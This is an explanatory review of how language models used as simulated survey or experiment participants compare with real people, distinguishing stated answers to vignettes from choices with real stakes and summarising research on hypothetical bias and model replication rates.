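# Stated vignette answers and revealed preferences in simulated human participants

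## Background: stated answers, revealed choices and simulated participants

A simulated participant is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that a researcher has prompted to answer a survey or experiment as a described person would. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and AI researchers use simulated participants, largely because real people are slow and expensive to recruit. Researchers usually test a simulation by comparing its answers with those that real people gave to the same questions. Most of these questions describe an imaginary situation, and the answers have no real consequences. The human answers therefore record what people say they would do, which can differ from what they do.

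### One donation, three numbers

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants earned a place in a lottery for £97. Each decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The instructions give the example of Alice, who chooses to keep £50 and donate £47. She may well not win, but the split is binding if she does, so she has reason to choose as though the money were already hers.

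Now suppose a questionnaire describes the same lottery to Alice and asks how much she would give, but no lottery exists. She might write £47 again, or she might write £60, and neither answer would change her bank balance. Suppose also that a researcher gives a language model the questionnaire and a few facts about Alice, such as her age, education and politics, and asks for the number she would write. The model outputs £58.

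There are three quantities here: Alice's real choice (£47), her stated answer (£60) and the model's simulated answer (£58). The last two figures are invented for illustration. The £13 gap between what Alice says and what she does is hypothetical bias, the difference between results with hypothetical and with real stakes. The £2 gap between the model's answer and Alice's own answer to the same question is imitation error. The usual test measures only this second gap, so the model does well on it. But the model's answer is £11 higher than what the charity would get from her, and checking it against the questionnaire would not reveal that error.

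Making both the imaginary and the real request to one person is awkward, because someone who has just written £60 may feel bound to give that amount. Researchers can avoid this problem by making each request to a different group. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman did so in a field experiment on voluntary contributions to a national park in Costa Rica, where some subjects gave money and others only stated what they would contribute. This design measures hypothetical bias as the difference between the two groups' averages, so researchers can't tell how large the bias is for any one person.

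### Stated and revealed preferences

The short written scenario in Alice's questionnaire is a vignette. A participant reads it and answers questions about it, and the answers have no consequences. A stated preference is one that a researcher infers from what people say they would choose, pay, do or approve of.

Environmental economists have relied on stated preferences for decades because clean air and wild rivers have no market price. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a method called contingent valuation, in which a questionnaire sets up an imaginary market for the good, including the institutions that would provide it and how people would pay for it, and then asks respondents directly what it is worth to them. The usual measure is willingness to pay, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines as the most a person would voluntarily pay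 to get an improvement; its counterpart, willingness to accept, is the least the person would take to go without it. Contingent valuation rests on the assumption that respondents behave as they would in a real market.

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from choices that had consequences for the chooser or for others. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, tie the term to choices people make in actual markets. Experiments with real stakes, where a participant's choice leads to actual payment, cost, effort or harm, apply the same idea in laboratories and on survey platforms. The £97 donation is a revealed preference in this wider sense, but an answer of £97 on a questionnaire is not, even if the scenario is described in identical words.

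Experimenters often care less about the amount than about what moves it. Suppose they pick half of the participants at random and tell them that most people gave £50. The treatment effect of that sentence is the average donation among those who read it minus the average among those who did not. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, write the typical hypothesis of such a study as

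E[Y | S = s₁] > E[Y | S = s₂],

where Y is the outcome, S is the text that participants see, and E[Y | S = s₁] is the average outcome among people who saw the first version.

Donation amounts can be wrong even when the estimated treatment effect is right. If imaginary stakes raise the average donation by £13 in both groups, the difference between the groups stays the same. If they raise it by £13 in one group and £3 in the other, the estimated effect is off by £10. Alpizar and colleagues could examine both kinds of error because they varied how anonymous contributions were and what subjects learned about other people's contributions, both among subjects who paid and among those who only named a sum. A simulation may also get the amounts right and the effects wrong, or the reverse.

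### What makes a choice incentive-compatible

A procedure is incentive-compatible when participants do best for themselves by reporting what they really prefer. Using real money does not guarantee this. If a shopkeeper asks what a sweatshirt is worth to a customer and then charges that amount, the customer will name a low number. Alice's lottery is incentive-compatible because she and the charity get the split she picks.

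For prices, the standard solution is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure (BDM), published in 1964. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) describes a version with a university sweatshirt. Each participant stated the most she would pay, and the experimenters compared this with a price drawn at random. If the random price was at or below her stated price, she had to buy the sweatshirt at the random price; otherwise, she could not buy it.

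Her answer therefore determines whether she buys, but not what she pays. Suppose the sweatshirt is worth $20 to her. If she states $30 and the random price is $25, she has to pay $5 more than the sweatshirt is worth to her. If she states $12 and the random price is $15, she misses a purchase that would have left her $5 better off. Misstating her value leaves her worse off whenever the random price falls between the true value and the stated one, and makes no difference at other prices, so she can lose by it but never gain.

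The same argument can be written algebraically, using the notation of *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025). A buyer who reports the value v̂ gets the product and pays the random price p when v̂ ≥ p. If the product is worth v to her, she gains v − p when she buys and zero when she does not. She therefore wants to buy at every price below v and at none above it, and reporting v̂ = v ensures this.

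*On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* points to a growing body of experiments in which the prices people state shift with the distribution of the random prices, although in theory that distribution should be irrelevant. A BDM price is a better-disciplined measurement than a survey answer, but it can still depend on how it is elicited.

When a question is hypothetical, Alice ends up with the same money whatever she answers, so she has no financial reason to lie or to think hard. She may still answer truthfully out of habit or goodwill, but in many experiments hypothetical and real choices differ.

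### How researchers run a simulated participant

The routine begins with a persona, a description of the person the model is to imitate. It can be very brief. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), an early study of this kind, varied only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson". More commonly, researchers list traits like age, gender and education, in the style of "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The most detailed prompts include a particular person's earlier survey answers or a long interview transcript, and researchers call the result that person's "digital twin".

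The scenario follows the persona and is as close as possible to what a human participant would have read. In an experiment with two conditions, half of the simulated participants get one version of the text and half get the other. The question and the response scale come next. The response could be a sum between £0 and £97, a rating from 1 to 7, or a choice between two options. Aher and colleagues wrote their questions as sentences with a gap at the end, so that the model's most natural continuation was the participant's answer.

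One answer from one prompt is weak evidence, because a language model picks each next word at random from a set of weighted possibilities and may answer differently on the next run. Researchers therefore collect many answers, over many personas, and call the pool a silicon sample. When a question allows only a few answers, they can instead read the model's probabilities directly, as Aher and colleagues did. Suppose that a persona has to accept or reject an offer of money, and that the model assigns a probability of 0.54 to "accept", 0.36 to "reject" and 0.10 to other text. Dividing the first two figures by their sum, 0.90, gives a 60% chance of accepting and a 40% chance of rejecting, the same proportions that endless repeated runs would produce among valid answers. Aher and colleagues call that sum the validity rate. They reworded their prompts until it was close to 1 before looking at the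 outcomes, so that they could not adjust the wording to get the result they hoped for.

Finally, the researcher averages the simulated answers within each condition, calculates the treatment effect as the difference between the averages, and compares it with the human effect. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* applies this procedure to an archive of 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 119,330 human participants in total. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reconstructs the protocols of published studies and runs 6,588 simulated participants through them for each setup it tests. It scores whether the human and simulated evidence agree on the existence and direction of an effect, and separately scores whether the effects are similar in size.

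The persona's £97 does not exist, so the model has nothing at stake in this routine. A researcher can write in the prompt that the payment is real, but that changes only the text. Some prompts make it explicit that the exercise is hypothetical. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) uses models in place of respondents who choose between options with several attributes each. Its prompt describes the method as "based on stated preferences" and requests a "synthetic survey response record". To follow such a prompt well, a model only has to produce a good imitation of a survey answer.

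### Why alignment researchers want stand-ins

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, uses a lot of human judgement. Developers train models on people's comparisons of outputs, and test the finished systems by asking people to rate them. Simulated judges are much cheaper. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) estimates that an automated survey takes a day's work and costs a few hundred dollars, while a single simulated interview takes a few seconds and costs pennies. Anthis and colleagues name training new AI systems as one of the two main uses of simulated participants, along with studying human behaviour.

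*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of chatbots tuned to individual users, also ran a simulated version of its human experiment, giving a model each participant's demographics and self-described values. In one condition, the simulated user ranked four chatbots after reading the transcripts of that participant's conversations with them. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations with all four. *DxHF* (2025) studies a tool that helps people compare two pieces of text when they give feedback for training. It used simulated participants to vary how reliably a judge answers according to her true preference, which is hard to control in people.

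Rankings and comparisons of this kind are stated preferences. Someone who ranks a chatbot's reply first has not paid for it, acted on its advice or come back to it the next day. For some purposes a developer needs only the ranking, but others require evidence of behaviour, even though real choices are an imperfect guide to what people want. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had models try to persuade participants to support or oppose a public policy. It then asked participants whether they would sign a petition and whether they would donate some or all of a guaranteed bonus ($3 in the United States) to a civic non-profit. The non-profit was fictitious, but participants had to decide as if they would really lose the money. A simulated participant has no bonus to give up, so its "donation" in this test might track either what people actually give or what they would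 say they'd give in a questionnaire.

(A separate line of work, which includes *Alignment Revisited* (2025), applies the same pair of terms to the models themselves, comparing the principles in a model's general answers with its decisions in concrete scenarios. There the model is the object of study and stands in for nobody.)

There are reasons to expect simulated participants to match what people say more closely than what they do. Anthis and colleagues observe that internet text, which makes up most of what a language model learns from, reflects what people say there more than what they do in the world. Aher and colleagues suspected that experiments would be harder to simulate than surveys because people's actions sometimes contradict their answers. Hullman and colleagues describe the usual way of building trust in a simulation as "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers check the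 model against human data in one setting, then rely on it in related settings where no human data exist. If the human data were answers to vignettes, the check does not establish that the model can predict donations, purchases or votes.

How safe that step is depends on how well imitations of stated answers predict choices with real stakes. These predictions could be very good. Where people do roughly what they say, an accurate imitation of their answers also predicts their behavior fairly well. Even where people exaggerate, the exaggeration may be consistent enough to correct for.

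## Experiments on people: when hypothetical answers match real choices

Economists have distrusted imaginary choices since at least 1942, when W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman criticised studies that asked people to choose from hypothetical menus. By the end of the 1950s most experimental economists were paying participants according to what they chose. Moral psychologists instead built much of their evidence on vignettes. Researchers in both fields have since compared real choices with hypothetical ones, and the size of the gap depends heavily on what people are choosing.

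### Prices and gifts

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, counts 36 studies comparing hypothetical with real stakes in Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's 1999 review of economic experiments. In 26 of them (72%), the stakes shifted the typical value of at least one outcome. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because a study with many outcomes counts even if only one shifts. Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström's 2008 review covered 35 studies of willingness to pay. Two reported no hypothetical bias, and 16 reported a statistically significant bias, meaning one too large to attribute easily to chance. Studies therefore normally find some gap, but fewer than half of those in the 2008 review could establish one on their own.

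The direction of the bias is more consistent than its size. People routinely overstate what they would pay, above all in contingent valuation of public goods such as environmental services. Fitzgerald cites meta-analyses whose estimates of the overstatement range from 35% (Murphy and colleagues, 2005) to 200% (which he credits to List, 2001). Someone who would actually pay £10 towards a cleaner river would state £13.50 at the lower figure and £30 at the higher one.

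Hypothetical answers also exaggerate giving in some experiments, but not in others. The usual test is the dictator game, in which one participant receives money and decides how much to pass on to another, who has no say. Ceccato and colleagues (2018) had each dictator divide €5 between two envelopes, with real money in some rooms and hypothetical money in others. Fitzgerald estimates that hypothetical stakes raised the share passed on by about nine percentage points, or 46 cents. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, ran the game online with 1,195 people and a £1 endowment. One group played for real money, another had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and the third played for hypothetical money. Average giving did not differ significantly between the three groups. The smaller endowment may explain this result, because giving away half of £1 costs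 little, but the two experiments also differed in setting and recruitment.

The one difference in the £1 experiment was that hypothetical gifts varied less from person to person than real ones. Economists traditionally expect the opposite, since people with money at stake should choose more carefully and make fewer random errors. An older review of 31 studies found that real stakes nearly always brought results closer to what theory predicted. Fitzgerald suggests one possible reason imaginary money could narrow the spread, which is that people who are not paying much attention fall back on the social norm of an equal split. If that happens, a survey can produce the right average gift but the wrong number of people who give nothing.

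### Risk and patience

The best-known cases of agreement between hypothetical and real choices involve risk and delay. Researchers often measure risk attitudes with a list of paired lotteries, one safer and one riskier, in which the riskier lottery becomes more attractive from row to row. Choosing the safer lottery on more rows indicates a stronger dislike of risk. In a 2021 experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that the number of safer choices was practically the same with real and hypothetical money. Hackethal and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference on a similar list. For patience, a meta-analysis by Matousek and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference between real and hypothetical experiments in the average discount rate, the rate at which people mark down money that arrives later.

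Most of these results are failures to detect a difference, which can happen because a study is small or imprecise. The 2021 experiment is stronger because it included an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any gap larger than a margin considered negligible. However, Harrison and colleagues (2005) found hypothetical bias on lists of this kind.

The size of the stakes can also matter. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, studied the Allais paradox. In the classic version, people first choose between a certain £1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options, so expected utility theory, the standard account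 of rational choice under risk, requires the same preference in both. But many people take the certain million in the first and the £5 million gamble in the second. Gneezy and colleagues found that people departed from the theory more often as the stakes rose. So even if people make the same choices with imaginary money as with a few real pounds, they may choose differently when large real sums are at stake.

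### Paying to spare someone pain

The largest gap between hypothetical and real choices in this literature comes from a moral decision. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave participants £20 each and asked them to make 20 decisions. Each time, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock that another person was about to receive, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so someone who spent nothing could leave with £200. Participants met the other person, felt a mild sample shock and watched the apparent consequences of each decision on video. The other person was actually working for the experimenters, and the videos were prerecorded.

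The 20 people who faced this task kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said what they would do. Their answers averaged £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep any money at the other person's expense. FeldmanHall and colleagues had also described both versions to 88 other people and asked which would lead participants to inflict more harm. Most of them (74%) wrongly expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real.

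The format may explain some of this gap. The written scenario asked whether participants would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep the money, whereas the real task offered 20 chances to compromise. The researchers also recruited the real group for a study of economic decisions, while the scenario described a psychology experiment. They doubted that this second difference could explain so large an effect.

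A follow-up with new participants suggests that the lack of real money was not the main cause of the gap. One group read a longer description. A second worked through all 20 decisions on a computer, knowing they were imaginary. A third also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but still had no real money at stake and could cause no pain. The sum people kept rose with each step towards the real task, and the third group kept almost exactly as much as the people who had played for real. That group had only 15 members, so the match could be partly luck. But its stakes were all hypothetical, which suggests that much of the original gap arose because the written scenario gave so little detail.

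### Mice, people and the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards a single bystander. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with live animals. Each student entered a room with five mice in one cage and one mouse in another. An experimenter explained that a painful but non-lethal shock would reach the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked, whether or not the student pressed the button. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% left the button alone. Among 83 students who only read about the situation, 34% said they would leave it alone.

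As in the £20 experiment, people were more willing to cause harm in the real situation than in the hypothetical one, but this time the harmful act reduced total suffering. People's tendency to describe themselves as less selfish than they are therefore doesn't fully explain the direction of hypothetical bias in moral choices.

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether people's answers to ten standard written dilemmas predicted their choice about the mice. In the written mouse dilemma, people with a stronger preference for minimising total harm had higher odds of choosing to redirect the shock (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation). In the real one, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. However, students who favoured minimising harm in their written answers had fewer doubts about the real decision and felt less uncomfortable with it.

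This second finding is weaker than it first appeared. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish a difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point and added that their study was far too small for that test. Students also doubted the shocks, afterwards putting the chance that no shock would come at 55% on average. Only 12 said they had been certain, though, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

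A larger study replaced the mice with people. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an early version of the paper, describes 438 participants who could let two people receive a painful shock or direct it to a third person instead. Unlike in the mouse study, participants' answers to written dilemmas, given two weeks earlier, predicted their real choices. The later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, calls the relation moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest".

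Participants then watched the shocks and made the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly, and according to Bostyn, a person's first decision did not predict the second. If a real choice doesn't predict the same person's next real choice a few minutes later, we can't expect a questionnaire to predict it well. Some of what looks like hypothetical bias may be ordinary inconsistency.

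The kind of harm may also matter. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared real and hypothetical trolley problems before the mouse study. One of their experiments affected how many donated meals different children received. Bostyn and Roets suggest that some of the two research groups' results may differ because taking away a benefit is different from inflicting pain.

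### Swiss voters and German employers

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided citizenship applications by referendum. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and integration, then voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) saw that these leaflets were close to real-life vignettes. In 2014 they sampled 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, showed them invented applicants with the same attributes, and compared each attribute's effect in the survey with its effect in the votes.

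Origin mattered most in the real votes. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education lowered the chance of rejection by about three points, and sex and age made almost no difference. The effects in the survey closely matched those in the real votes, even though respondents had an obvious reason to hide a prejudice against certain nationalities, particularly because the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin.

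The match varied with the survey's layout. Each respondent saw one of five designs, which presented applicants singly or in pairs, as a paragraph or as a table of attributes (a conjoint design). One of the designs forced a choice between two applicants. The closest match came from tables that showed two applicants side by side and let respondents accept or reject each one. That design's estimates were within two percentage points of the real effects on average. The design that described a single applicant in a paragraph looked more like the original leaflet but matched less closely. The choice of respondents favoured a match, because Hainmueller and colleagues analysed only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. But more than ten years separated the votes from the survey, which made a match harder to achieve.

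A German study of hiring matched the people in its two halves even more closely and reached the opposite result. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to complete a survey with nearly identical applicants, this time openly fictitious, and 480 did. Each employer saw eight applicants, each with a short cover letter, CV and school certificate, and chose whom to invite to the next stage.

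The overall invitation rates were similar, at 54% for the real applications and 59% in the survey, but the effects of applicants' characteristics differed. A Turkish name lowered the chance of a real invitation by seven percentage points but made no difference in the survey. Applicants who had started college and dropped out were 2.8 points more likely than other school leavers to get a real invitation, which was not a significant difference, but five points less likely to get one in the survey.

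Forster and Neugebauer tested several explanations for the mismatch. It remained when they looked only at respondents with little tendency to give socially approved answers, or only at those who took their time. It also remained when they limited the real applications to employers who had answered the survey, so the low response rate of 16% does not explain it. They could not remove one difference between the two settings. Survey respondents made their final choices with all eight applicants on one page, while in reality each firm received a single fictitious application among its genuine ones.

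### What separates agreement from disagreement

Embarrassment, the obvious explanation, fits these two studies poorly. Swiss respondents revealed a preference they had strong reason to conceal, and German employers misreported the effect of dropping out of college, even though it is a respectable thing for an employer to consider.

Richer descriptions don't reliably make hypothetical answers match real choices. They closed the gap completely in the experiment with the £20, but the German survey used unusually detailed vignettes and still failed. Gandhi (2023) reports 20 preregistered experiments with 16,071 participants, which tried to reproduce five real-world tests of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. The experiments varied how complex and specific the hypothetical scenarios were, and no version was consistently more accurate across the five settings.

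How much people give up in the real choice explains more of the cases. Swiss voters gave up nothing by accepting or rejecting an applicant, and giving away part of £1 costs very little. But inviting an applicant takes a firm's time, and cancelling every shock meant giving up as much as £200. Forster and Neugebauer similarly speculate that vignettes may work better for decisions that demand little of people, such as forwarding an email. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* bases a similar expectation on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological account of how intentions lead to actions. People should follow their intentions more closely when the personal risk is low.

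However, material stakes do not fully explain when hypothetical answers match real choices. Pressing the button exposed the students only to discomfort, but their real choices still differed from the written ones. Hypothetical and real choices mostly agree in lotteries, even though real lotteries involve money. This may be because no answer to a lottery question looks more virtuous than another, and because the real task also consists of written options. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, and few researchers have varied the material stakes while holding the rest of the situation fixed.

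### Bias in an average and bias in an effect

Similar invitation rates in the German study concealed two wrong effects. Fitzgerald shows why this can happen in any experiment. He separates two quantities that researchers often treat as one. The bias in an average is

E[Y(hypothetical) − Y(real)],

the average change in the outcome Y when the stakes become hypothetical. The bias in a treatment effect is the effect measured with hypothetical stakes minus the effect measured with real ones. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, here between the stakes and the treatment.

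For example, suppose a charity tests a new appeal against its old one and records the percentage of people who give.

| | Old appeal | New appeal | Effect of new appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real giving | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Hypothetical giving | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Hypothetical bias | 30 points | 40 points | 10 points |

The survey overstates the average in the control group, which sees the old appeal, by 30 percentage points. It overstates the effect of the new appeal by 10 points, so a charity that trusted it would expect three times the real gain. The relative increases are much closer, at 25% for real giving and 30% for hypothetical giving. Whether the survey is good enough can therefore depend on whether the charity needs to predict the number of extra donors or the percentage increase.

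Fitzgerald writes the general case as

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + error,

where D is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest, and S is 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. In the example, α is 20, β₁ is 5, β₂ is 30 and β₃ is 10. The bias in the effect is β₃. The bias in the average, taken over everyone in the experiment, is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who receive the treatment. If half of them see the new appeal, that comes to 30 + ½ × 10 = 35 points.

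The average bias mixes the two coefficients, so it can be zero even when the effect is badly wrong. If real giving still rises from 20% to 25%, but hypothetical giving rises from 15% to 30%, the average is 22.5% under both kinds of stakes when the groups are the same size. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that stakes do not matter, even though the hypothetical effect is three times the real one.

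Most of the studies that found no average difference for risk or patience varied only the stakes, so they cannot be used to estimate β₃ for any treatment. Even so, of the 46 articles that had cited one or both of two such studies by June 2025, 15 did so to justify using purely hypothetical data. Fitzgerald warns that comparisons between groups can also be wrong. If hypothetical money changes doctors' answers about risk more than students', a survey will misstate the difference between the two groups even when the overall average is right.

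To compare the two biases in practice, Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and a treatment. The first was the €5 dictator game, in which the money started either in the dictator's own envelope ("give") or in the other participant's ("take"). In the second, by Fang and colleagues (2021), people chose whether to buy a yogurt, some of them in a virtual-reality supermarket. The third, by Enke and colleagues (2023), tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Participants saw a number made from their birth year and phone number, then estimated a quantity between 0 and 100. The published article discusses the results, and the figures below come from an earlier working paper with the same title, Fitzgerald (2024). Standard errors, a measure of statistical uncertainty, are in brackets.

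| Experiment | Treatment | Bias in the average | Bias in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, % passed on | "Give" instead of "take" | +9.3 (2.6) | −9.5 (5.2) |
| Yogurt, % buying | Virtual reality | +18.2 (4) | +4.9 (8) |
| Estimates, 0–100 | Each extra point on the anchor | +6.0 (2.3) | +0.02 (0.07) |

In the dictator game, imaginary money made people more generous overall but shifted the effect of the "give" framing downwards by a similar amount. In the yogurt experiment, the bias in the effect is less than a third of the bias in the average. The anchoring figures are harder to compare because the last column shows the change for a single point on the anchor. For two people whose anchors differ by 50 points, the estimated bias would be about one point. Every participant in that experiment answered the hypothetical question first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed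 to the six-point difference in averages.

At the 5% level, all three biases in the averages are statistically significant and none of the biases in the effects is. The effects could still be biased. For the yogurt, the standard error is consistent with a bias anywhere from about −11 to +21 percentage points. Interactions are hard to estimate precisely, and published studies seldom report them. Fitzgerald shows algebraically that the bias in an average can't reveal the bias in an effect, but three imprecise estimates are little evidence of how large that bias usually is. The working paper called the bias in the average "irrelevant" to experiments on treatments, while the published article more cautiously calls it "not fully informative". In *Money Talks*, Fitzgerald sets out a design for directly testing whether hypothetical incentives distort the foreign-language effect, a change in people's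 decisions when they face a problem in a language other than their own.

Li and colleagues (2021) compared published studies that used real money with others that did not and found no significant difference in anchoring effects. Such a comparison is cheaper than running a new experiment, but it cannot isolate the effect of the stakes, because the researchers who pay participants are mostly economists, who may recruit different people and run their experiments differently from psychologists.

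Gandhi's nudge experiments add evidence from a wider range of treatments. The hypothetical scenarios consistently exaggerated how many people would act, but their estimates of each nudge's effect were noisy. A researcher might hope to correct the consistent exaggeration with some real data. The effect estimates would be harder to correct, because a correction that worked for one nudge could make the estimate for another worse.

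## Replications of scenario experiments: what the models have matched

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran 156 scenario-based (vignette) experiments from psychology and management on three language models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, and compared the results with those from people. *Nature Computational Science* published the study in August 2025 (Tsinghua SEM, 2025).

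### Why the researchers chose scenarios

The experiments came from five leading journals and were all published in the previous ten years. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the team first considered using AI for survey questionnaires but quickly dropped the idea. Li then realised that scenario experiments might suit a model better because their situations are invented. "Respondents don't necessarily need personal experience of the scenarios," Li said.

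A person and a model in a scenario experiment start from the same text, whereas a person in an experiment with real stakes also has money, time or comfort to lose. The team therefore picked the kind of experiment that puts a model at the smallest disadvantage. That was a sensible place to start, but it limits what we can learn about behaviour from the results.

The models did not cope with the original materials straight away. They sometimes stumbled over concepts that people find familiar, or gave identical answers on every run. The team adapted the materials, added explanations and set constraints meant to imitate a varied population. Changes like these can inflate a replication rate if researchers make them after seeing the results, which is why Aher and colleagues settled their wording first. The team then repeated the original statistical analyses as closely as it could, in nearly 700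 tests of main effects and more than 160 tests of interactions. (A main effect is a single condition's average effect; an interaction means that this effect depends on another condition.)

### Replication rates and inflated effects

The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, depending on the model. *The AI interviewer* reports that in an earlier version with 154 experiments, GPT-4 alone reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions, so the better result on interactions probably came from one of the newer models. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

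Some published findings are false, so a perfect simulation of people would score below 100%. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated a set of psychology studies with new human participants in 2015, it replicated only 39% of them. Those weren't the studies the models were tested on, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. A model that reproduces findings that don't hold up in people may be following the literature or the hypothesis instead of simulating how people respond.

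The simulated effects were also too large. Cui and colleagues measured effects with Fisher's z, which converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The models' z values were roughly two to three times the human ones. For example, a human correlation of 0.20 has a z of about 0.20. Doubling that z gives a correlation of 0.38, and tripling it gives 0.54.

Li's explanation is that people are noisy and distracted, while repeated calls all go to the same model, so its answers differ more between conditions and less within them. The smaller spread within conditions could inflate standardised effects on its own. Suppose a scenario about a rude manager lowers people's job satisfaction by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and their answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 points. The standardised effect is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. If the simulated employees show the same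 half-point drop but a standard deviation of only 0.6, the standardised effect is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The model would match the effect in points but overstate the standardised effect by a factor of 2.5, because its simulated employees' answers vary too little.

A narrow spread of answers also makes small differences statistically significant. When the human study had found no significant effect, the simulated replications produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. Cui and colleagues point out that cleaner data might reveal real effects that the human studies missed, but they warn that the models may overestimate effects.

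These figures make a significant simulated result hard to interpret. Suppose people showed an effect for 80 of 100 hypotheses. A model that finds 77% of those effects, and also reports an effect for 75% of the other 20 hypotheses, produces about 62 + 15 = 77 significant results. About 80% of those correspond to a human effect, which is the same as the share among all 100 hypotheses. In this example, significance in the simulation gives almost no information about whether people showed an effect. The direction of a simulated effect is more informative, since it matched the human direction about 80% of the time, although published hypotheses often run in the direction a reader would guess.

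Replication rates fell sharply for scenarios about race, gender and ethics. Li said the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the prompt told them to ignore social norms, and attributed this to developers' safeguards. People also adjust their questionnaire answers towards what others approve of, so on these topics a model's answers could differ from people's actual behaviour even more than people's own answers do.

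Cui and colleagues recommend models for pilot tests and quick checks of hypotheses, alongside human studies. Their evidence and conclusions concern scenarios. Li has also suggested a more ambitious use, in which companies build digital twins to test how employees might react before making a decision. Success on 156 imagined situations doesn't establish that a model can predict how employees would behave after a real pay cut.

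### Advertisements and brand messages

A replication of marketing research that also excluded behavioural measures produced similar rates. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) started from 210 studies published in the *Journal of Marketing* between January 2023 and May 2024. They kept only true experiments that had available materials and required no physical actions or behavioural measures, such as eye-tracking or records of later purchases. That left 45 studies from 14 papers, with 133 findings about how people respond to media messages.

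The team created 19,447 personas to match the original samples and gave each its own instance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The personas received the original text, images and questions. They reproduced 76% of the 111 main effects and 68% of all 133 findings, which implies that they reproduced only six or seven of the 22 interactions.

Interactions matter a lot to marketers, who want to know which message works on which customers. They also matter for predicting real choices from hypothetical ones, because hypothetical bias in a treatment effect is an interaction between the treatment and whether the choice is hypothetical or real. A model that predicts interactions poorly in general may predict this one poorly too.

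### Earlier simulations of games, prices and obedience

The early simulations were much smaller but included more real behaviour. In a paper first circulated in 2022, Aher and colleagues simulated four well-known experiments. The first was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In the second, participants judged whether confusing sentences such as "The old man the boat" were grammatical. The third was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, and the fourth asked participants to estimate obscure numerical facts.

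The largest model reproduced the main human finding in the first three experiments but failed in the fourth because its answers were too accurate. Most participants simulated by recent models gave the melting point of aluminium as exactly 660 degrees Celsius, which few real people know. Aher and colleagues suspected that training models to be truthful had made them worse at imitating people who don't know the answer.

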